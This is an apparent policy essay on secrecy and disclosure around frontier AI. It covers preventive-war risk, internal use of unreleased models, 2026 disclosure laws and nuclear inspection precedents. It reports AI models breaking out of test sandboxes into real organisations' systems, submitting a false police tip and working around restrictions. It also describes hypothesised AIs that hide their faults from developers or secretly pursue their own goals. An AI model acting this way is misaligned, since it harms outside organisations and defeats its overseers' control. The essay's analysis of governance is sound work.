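Israel has bombed both open and hidden nuclear projects. In 1981 it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iraq had declared and international inspectors had visited, because it did not trust what Iraq would do with the reactor later. Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had kept secret but Israeli intelligence had found.

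Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, develops the case for concealment in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The chapter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mueller defines as AI that can do a broad range of complex tasks better than humans and can improve itself. Hiding a site makes it harder to hit, and a state that expects its attack to fail has less reason to try. Openness may calm a rival's suspicions, but it can also help the rival attack. Mazarr likewise recommends that the US hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure and promise not to attack China's. But Mazarr also wants the US to learn as much as possible about Chinese projects, so if both countries followed this advice, each would be trying to uncover what the other was hiding.

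A country can partly protect its AI projects without secrecy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole American AI industry more resilient. If a country has spare data centres, a rival gains little by destroying one, even if it knows where they all are. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept less protection of this kind, because they fear that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

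Disclosure could also persuade a rival that AI is more dangerous than it had thought. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from Burdette and Demelash's research that an AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In his view, advisers who explain the technology honestly to politicians could therefore increase the risk. Mueller gives a milder warning that the leading country should avoid overselling what AGI will do for its army. This is a good argument against boasting but a weaker one against disclosure, because a government that hears nothing official can still hear what companies tell their investors, and Mueller notes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate.

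Fearon, in another chapter of the same collection, now questions whether the expected shift in power would happen. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to fear nuclear retaliation from a rival without it, because the weaker state could disconnect its weapons from outside networks, choose between plans at random, or even smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. If he is right, a rival's getting to AGI first doesn't justify a preventive war. But his argument can reassure governments only if they accept it. A state could still start a war over a false belief, and the limits of a secret project are hard to demonstrate to outsiders.

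The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world safer. Before AGI arrives, states will be unsure what their rivals can do, and Kreps thinks this uncertainty causes more miscalculation than the technology itself. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the US and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. Faster development would shorten the period of uncertainty, leaving less time for such mistakes. AGI might also help governments forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

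Kreps's argument does not defend secret racing, because it assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs. Kreps admits that a state which opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Speed also makes the commitment problem worse, because a state that expects to lose power within months may not have the time to negotiate that a slower decline would allow. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects that fast competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, which leaves little time to build trust gradually in the way Kreps describes.

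### Whom the Manhattan Project kept in the dark

The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of the American government. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew what its funding was for. In 1943 the Secretary of War asked Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, to leave one large project alone, and Truman agreed. He got a full briefing only in April 1945, after becoming president.

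The Soviet Union learned of the secret US atomic bomb project during the war. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later passed on details of the plutonium bomb's design. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him in July 1945 that the US had a new weapon of unusual force. The Soviet Union copied the plutonium design for its first test in 1949.

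Secrecy worked against Germany, whose captured physicists at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. It also worked for the Soviet Union after the war. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Some Americans had called for a preventive war while only the US had the bomb, but Truman rejected it. A war would have been very destructive, and the belief that the Soviet bomb was years away may also have reduced the pressure to act. If so, Soviet secrecy helped keep the peace, as in the example where B puts the danger at only 10%.

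An American AI project would probably not stay hidden from China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that American security is unlikely to stop China from tracking technical developments inside US projects. Secrecy would then mainly keep information from Congress, the public, and countries with weaker intelligence services. Arnold thinks China's laboratories are harder to infiltrate, so the US would probably have more trouble watching a Chinese project. Spying is also a poor substitute for an official declaration, because a government may distrust what its spies report and often can't tell its allies or parliament how it knows. The Soviet security chief Lavrentiy Beria, for example, suspected that some of the stolen atomic bomb secrets were planted.

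### Games and models of a crisis

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams representing technology companies and governments such as the US and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This supports the claim that fear of losing can lead to an attack. However, the evidence comes from the developers' observations of play, which don't compare hidden and open projects, and players risk much less by starting a war than real leaders do.

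*Infinite Potential* describes a RAND crisis exercise in which participants acted as senior advisers to the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was finding out who or what was responsible, so that participants could shape an international response. The exercise didn't test secrecy between states, but a government would face the same problem if its training run failed and it suspected a rival of sabotage.

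*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to find what each side would most likely do in several versions of a race to AGI. When Root adds dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible. That result depends on the payoffs Root assigns, and real governments would first have to agree that the shared dangers exist.

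## Unreleased models inside companies, and what the law makes companies disclose

METR argued in 2025 that powerful AI, unlike most products, can endanger the public before it is released. A thief could copy an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that its developer never intended, and any of these could harm people who didn't know the model existed. Most product safety rules apply at the point of sale because the buyer bears most of the risk. Carmakers crash-test a new car before they sell it, and hardly anyone outside the factory is in danger until then. METR wanted AI developers to take precautions earlier, as laboratories that study dangerous pathogens must do long before they have anything to sell.

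The danger is probably greatest if a company secretly uses its best model to build better ones. The few people who know may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. If it is safe, they may still gain great power before anyone else notices.

### A few judges with a stake in the outcome

In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the company that builds it to hide it for months while using it to automate research. A few dozen people would check whether the AI could be trusted, and an even smaller group of company leaders and executive branch officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. For example, the leaders and officials might have to decide whether to spend a lot of time and money on a redesign that would make the AI's reasoning easier to monitor, when the AI already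 seemed to be behaving well.

Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few AIs that try to stop their developers from noticing or fixing their faults, so good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI is safe. Even one such AI could be catastrophic once it is more capable than its overseers. Developers couldn't establish safety by calculation either, because nobody has equations that predict what goals training will produce. SpaceX's test rockets still explode, even though its engineers can simulate them with well-understood physics. Kokotajlo therefore wants companies to publish a safety case, meaning their argument that the AI is safe, and to let outsiders study the model. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the question, though he gives no basis for that figure. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from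 people it doesn't employ.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that a company might automate its research with an AI that secretly pursued its own goals, or even use that AI in place of human safety researchers. The AI would gain access to more resources as the company came to rely on it. The report acknowledges that there was no public evidence either way about how carefully companies supervised their internal AI.

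The people judging an AI's safety would also gain a lot from a favourable answer. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei concedes part of the problem. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

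Amodei thinks competition can improve companies' conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some applicants name a practice only to show they would fit in, which may mislead the other companies about what attracts talent. A bigger limitation is that recruits can reward only what they know about, so this kind of competition does little to improve how a company treats a model it has never mentioned.

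### Power that outsiders can't see

An AI that does exactly what its owners want could still be dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders could instruct an obedient AGI to help them take over the US government. Less extremely, he describes leaders who are tempted to ask their AI how to avoid prosecution for their earlier reckless decisions. He expects them to tell the president about the project, because a president who knew the secret would treat an employee who spoke out as a traitor. Telling the White House would protect the project without giving Congress or the courts any control over it.

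Stix and colleagues add that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that can automate their work gets further ahead and can then automate more. It also has less reason to sell its best models, and some systems might only ever be used in-house. If progress became fast enough, the company could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before legislators knew there was anything to regulate.

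There is less evidence for this danger than for misplaced trust in an AI. No company is known to have tried anything similar, and the argument depends on one project getting far ahead of the rest, while leads in 2026 have lasted only months. But incident reports would be least likely to reveal this danger, because an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would cause no incidents. To detect it, outsiders would need to know what the AI could do and what the company was using it for.

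### Why Kokotajlo stopped defending secrecy

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make AGI more dangerous because rivals would hear of a breakthrough and race harder, and the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. A serious slowdown would require countries to agree to proceed carefully together. He had also wrongly assumed that the only alternative to secrecy was to publish the weights and code. He had hoped to prevent tyranny by making sure good people built AGI first, but he now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power.

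Kokotajlo's premise that everyone is already going at full speed looks weaker than it did in 2025. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic has put off training its next model from November to January. A company that is holding back can still speed up if it learns that a rival is ahead, as in Ding's model. However, a rival can only match a pause that it knows about, and both companies made theirs public, which supports Kokotajlo's conclusion that slowing down together requires openness.

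Kokotajlo's proposals go well beyond reports to a regulator. Once a company's AI reached a set score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using in-house. Employees could publicly criticise the safety case without asking permission. The weights would stay secret, but some researchers might work for a rival or a foreign government and use a model's outputs to train an imitation. A smaller group of screened researchers would lower that risk and still provide many more critics than a company has now.

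### Leaks, panic and tests that nobody runs

Kokotajlo admits that disclosure would give some bad actors information sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate this harm. He argues that foreign intelligence services will already know much of it, and that an argument that a model is safe doesn't help anyone build a faster one. In a proposal presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, Charnock and colleagues more usefully distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing alignment practices generally reveals no weak points, but publishing the details of safeguards can make them easier to defeat.

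Companies may also fear how the public will react. Patel expects AI to start replacing some office workers entirely within a year or two, and every release could then bring calls for a crackdown, while the same work done in secret would bring none. This explains why a company would want secrecy, but not why the public should accept it. METR points out that people can protect themselves better if they know what AI can do. For example, someone who knows that a model can produce perfectly realistic photographs can be suspicious of photographs. The revelations of 2026 have so far caused political pressure rather than panic. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor quoted by Stanton, says voters used the November midterm elections to show that they were "unhappy about AI".

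The most serious objection is that a company may avoid looking for problems if it has to publish whatever it finds. In response, Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential. They also warn that a company could use published reports to defend its own rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Confidential review reduces the risk of public embarrassment, but a company could still worry about what a regulator would do. Legislators can address this avoidance more directly by making the tests compulsory, so that failing to run them is a violation.

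### Break-ins that took months to find

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI models had harmed outsiders during their developers' tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which described unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The break-ins happened in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic checked, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

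That search missed some records. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

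The January case is the closest to what METR had warned about, because Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems before Anthropic released it in February. Anthropic didn't know about the break-in for at least six months, and the public found out on 9 September.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a problem much faster. On 4 August it described a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did this in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This rate isn't comparable with the six in 141,006, because the institute deliberately gave the model internet access in every run and counted any action outside the test's intended scope, not only break-ins.

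Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Fortune reported in October that one form was a false tip about unsolved murders, which Claude had submitted on a Philadelphia police site in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

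Without these disclosures, an affected organisation might have noticed an intruder, but it would have struggled to tell that the intruder was an AI model in a test, or that other organisations had been affected for the same reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so the public had a general warning. But the reports didn't mention that the faults had led to real break-ins, because Anthropic didn't know this at the time.

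Disclosure twice led to more scrutiny at Anthropic. The company began its search because OpenAI had gone public, and it found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. But the search also brought headlines about Anthropic's models going rogue, which a company that never searched would have avoided. The prospect of such publicity could discourage companies from looking for incidents, and a voluntary system depends on their willingness to accept it.

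### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the main American law on frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, so the public gets no such report on a model that isn't released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which facts about internal use companies have to give.

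*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be useless, but waiting for certainty could leave people unprotected. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose enough for the government to check. The study adds that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

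The break-ins of 2026 show why. SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

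The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that breaks into three companies without injuring anyone probably doesn't meet this definition, so Anthropic's disclosures seem to have gone beyond what California required. Even if the definition had covered the break-ins, the 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic would not have had to report the January break-in until August.

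New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53. It also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

The EU's AI Act can give the earliest warning of a new model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. This may happen before training ends. But the duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear whether this exempts a model that does AI research, since its work goes into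 the company's next product.

Companies can show they comply with the Act by signing its voluntary Code of Practice. The Code requires a company's report on a model to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. But the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, so regulators may learn about months of internal use only afterward. The Code is better than SB 53 on incidents because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

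In April 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal use, because they didn't limit the word "deploy" to public or commercial release. Legislators shouldn't rely on that reading. SB 53, which California passed five months later, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and covers internal use only through separate clauses.

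The US federal government has no comparable law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare described the result in October as a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Because the 30 days are counted back from release, the framework may not cover models that a company never plans to release.

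| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) | US early-access framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is due on unreleased models | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports | Notice of large models intended for the market | Access shortly before release |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office | Federal government |
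| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None published |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None published |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Operating, terms not public |

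The American fines are small. California's maximum is about a thousandth of the cost of a leading training run, so a company might well pay it to protect a valuable secret. A European fine, by contrast, could reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. The American laws may still work through embarrassment and lawsuits, since a false statement to a regulator leaves a written record. Charnock and colleagues think companies therefore have only weak incentives to mislead.

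### What fuller disclosure would add

Charnock and colleagues say companies should disclose four categories of information about internal models. The table compares these categories with current law and with the legislative plan Amodei published in November 2026.

| Category | Examples from Charnock and colleagues | Current law on unreleased models | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks, differences from public models | No duty to give test scores | Compulsory tests by government or licensed outsiders |
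| Usage | Tasks, independence from human direction, human review of changes to training | Covered only as far as risk summaries mention it | A waiting period before a model helps build its successor |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards, attempts to defeat them, results of misalignment tests | General description in the public framework | Risk assessment when training or internal use begins |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, staff access, responses to worrying behaviour | General description in the framework, some incident reports | Outside evaluators based inside the company |

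Current disclosure law is weakest on capabilities and usage, the facts that would reveal a small group gaining power. Charnock and colleagues want new benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model, or at least every 90 days. They recognise that companies will resist some requests, and they identify four that offer a lot of benefit for little risk: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, how much of the training process human experts review, and which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond.

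A regulator would also need some way to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside could examine its models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Both arrangements were voluntary, and none of the laws in the table above requires a company to accept them.

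Amodei's plan would require every frontier company to give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Parekh compares this to bank supervisors keeping examiners on site. Companies would also have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents, with sensitive details going only to evaluators or regulators.

The plan would also let the government act on what it learned. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei now wants it to be able to stop internal use and training runs as well, through a defined process that would prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". To slow the whole industry, he would rather hold back models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security than cap the computing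 power companies can use. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to requiring a licence to train models.

Amodei's waiting period could start at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Patel wants the model to be publicly available during the wait, arguing that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. This argument is strong when the company can't control the model's own behaviour, because a model that helps to train its successor can do more lasting damage than one that answers customers' questions. It is weaker when the danger is misuse, because a company might reasonably trust screened employees with a model that anonymous users could use to make weapons.

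The plan's future is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor quoted by Stanton, expects President Trump to veto any bill they pass, while Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". OpenAI's leaders published a rival essay on the same day as Amodei's. It calls for shared limits on AI but gives the government no role in enforcing them.

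A new regulator would also need experts who don't depend on the companies, and there aren't many. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study, one now works for Anthropic, another for OpenAI and a third for the California office that receives the companies' reports.

### Beyond the reach of national law

All of these rules target companies. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and its main duties apply only to developers with more revenue than a government laboratory would have. Stix and colleagues mention that governments may one day merge with frontier companies or partly nationalise them. The reporting duties could then lapse just as the project became more secret and more alarming to other countries.

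Disclosure laws are hard to apply to foreign developers that don't sell abroad. A Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has to follow the AI Act, but one that uses a model only in its own data centres in China has no obligations under EU or Californian law. American companies could therefore face strict rules about internal models while their foreign competitors faced none. Amodei would respond by restricting China's access to chips and foreign data centres, which may slow Chinese developers but would not give outsiders information about their work.

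Regulators also can't freely share what they learn. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention other countries. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. The AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only if they have an agreement that protects it. These limits are reasonable because a report on an internal model could help a thief or a competitor. But even if companies complied perfectly with every law in force, the Chinese government would learn almost nothing about an American company's secret model. Amodei also wants better protection for American algorithms. The main official channel between the two governments is a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't oblige either side to declare what it is building.

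## The nuclear model of declarations and inspections

Governments have tried for 80 years to learn what their rivals are doing with nuclear technology without relying on spies. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted them to start in 1944, before anyone had a bomb. They turned him down but later set up an international inspectorate, and for about three decades the US and Russia let each other's inspectors visit their missile bases.

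### Bohr's open world and the plans of 1946

Bohr learned of the British-American bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. The next year he met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about it and begin talks on international control. He expected any country's lead to be temporary, because bombs would become easier to make. He argued that to prevent a secret race, countries would have to share their scientific discoveries and open every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, to international control, which they would accept only in return for a guarantee of common security. He thought the offer had to come early, since a country that waited until it was far ahead would seem to be threatening the others. By 1948 he wanted the US to offer complete openness to any country that would reciprocate. He later published extracts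 from his memoranda in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Bohr never explained how control would work in practice. Roosevelt left their meeting mainly thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. In August 1945, the US published a semi-technical account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, which helped Soviet scientists but did not make the two governments trust each other. This was a poor test of Bohr's idea because he wanted openness to be mutual.

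The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from five consultants to the State Department. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, concluded that inspection alone would fail, although the consultants had started by looking for a good inspection system. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. One type of uranium plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people running the plants, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work.

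The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. A country that built its own enrichment plant would be in violation, whatever the plant was for. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed. The plan depended on uranium being the only practical starting point for a bomb, and the consultants conceded that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

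President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it much tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the US kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at once. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

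Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

But even sincere negotiators would have faced two hard problems. Whoever moved first would give up something it couldn't get back if the other side then walked away. The second problem was the transparency-security trade-off: information that proves compliance can also expose the inspected state to attack, espionage or imitation. The American committee that forwarded the consultants' report estimated that the facts needed merely to discuss the plan could save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

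The Authority might not have worked for long anyway. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), by the 1950s uranium ore had turned out to be too plentiful for anyone to control all the mines.

### How inspectors check a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a much weaker version of the Authority. It leaves nuclear material under national control and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and accept these checks, known as safeguards.

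The operator of a plant first lists every batch of material, with its type, quantity, form and location, and the state sends the list to the agency. Inspectors then visit, count the items and measure some of them. They compare what they find with what the records imply:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg should have 110 kg. If the inspectors find 108 kg, they ask the operator to explain the missing 2 kg, and they check the records and measure again. If the state can't resolve a serious discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

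Inspectors leave numbered seals on containers and cameras in storage halls between visits. If a seal is intact, they don't need to measure the contents again. A broken seal or a gap in the camera record doesn't prove that anyone took anything, but the inspectors then have to recount.

Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency also compares a state's declarations and the inspectors' findings with outside information, such as news reports, scientific articles and facts that other states volunteer. The agency uses all three to reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

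The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
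| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The target time for detection should roughly match the time needed to make bomb parts, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. This assumes the state has already built and tested everything else. For plutonium metal the match is poor, since a well-prepared state could finish in ten days, three weeks before its next inspection. Measurement is another weakness. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without anyone being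 sure that any was missing. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly to make up for this.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency's ordinary inspections covered only declared material and agreed points around it.

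After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Within months, despite Iraqi obstruction, they found an undeclared effort to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets. The US had used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so few people expected to find it in Iraq. Iraq had also begun a crash plan in 1990 to take highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. The agency's accounts for Iraq had been accurate but covered only what Iraq declared.

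The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state under the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared work.

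By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Even with a protocol, establishing that there is no sign of a hidden programme is much harder than checking what a state has declared. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in 2024, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

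Detecting a problem doesn't solve it either. In 2025 the head of the IAEA said that Iran had stockpiled over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and that the agency could not confirm that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. Military attacks that June then interrupted inspections. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the agency still lacked full access (IAEA, 2025).

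Safeguards also place few demands on the strongest countries. Inspectors check only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, the UK and the US, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International). The US and China, which lead in AI, have therefore never accepted the kind of inspection that countries like Japan accept. The START treaties, rather than safeguards, provide a precedent for inspections between armed rivals.

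### The START treaties

The Soviet Union refused for decades to let American inspectors in. The first treaties limiting nuclear missiles, in the 1970s, relied on national technical means, meaning satellites, signals interception and other monitoring that a state carries out without the other side's permission. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, say Soviet leaders feared for the security of their bases and for their authority at home if Western audiences saw too much. In the mid-1980s they decided they needed less secrecy. An abstract for the Open World Conference (2025) credits the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, with several initiatives that opened Soviet weapons programmes to foreign scrutiny. Bohr had hoped openness would improve relations between the powers. In this case Soviet leaders changed their minds first, though the inspections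 that followed may well have reinforced the change.

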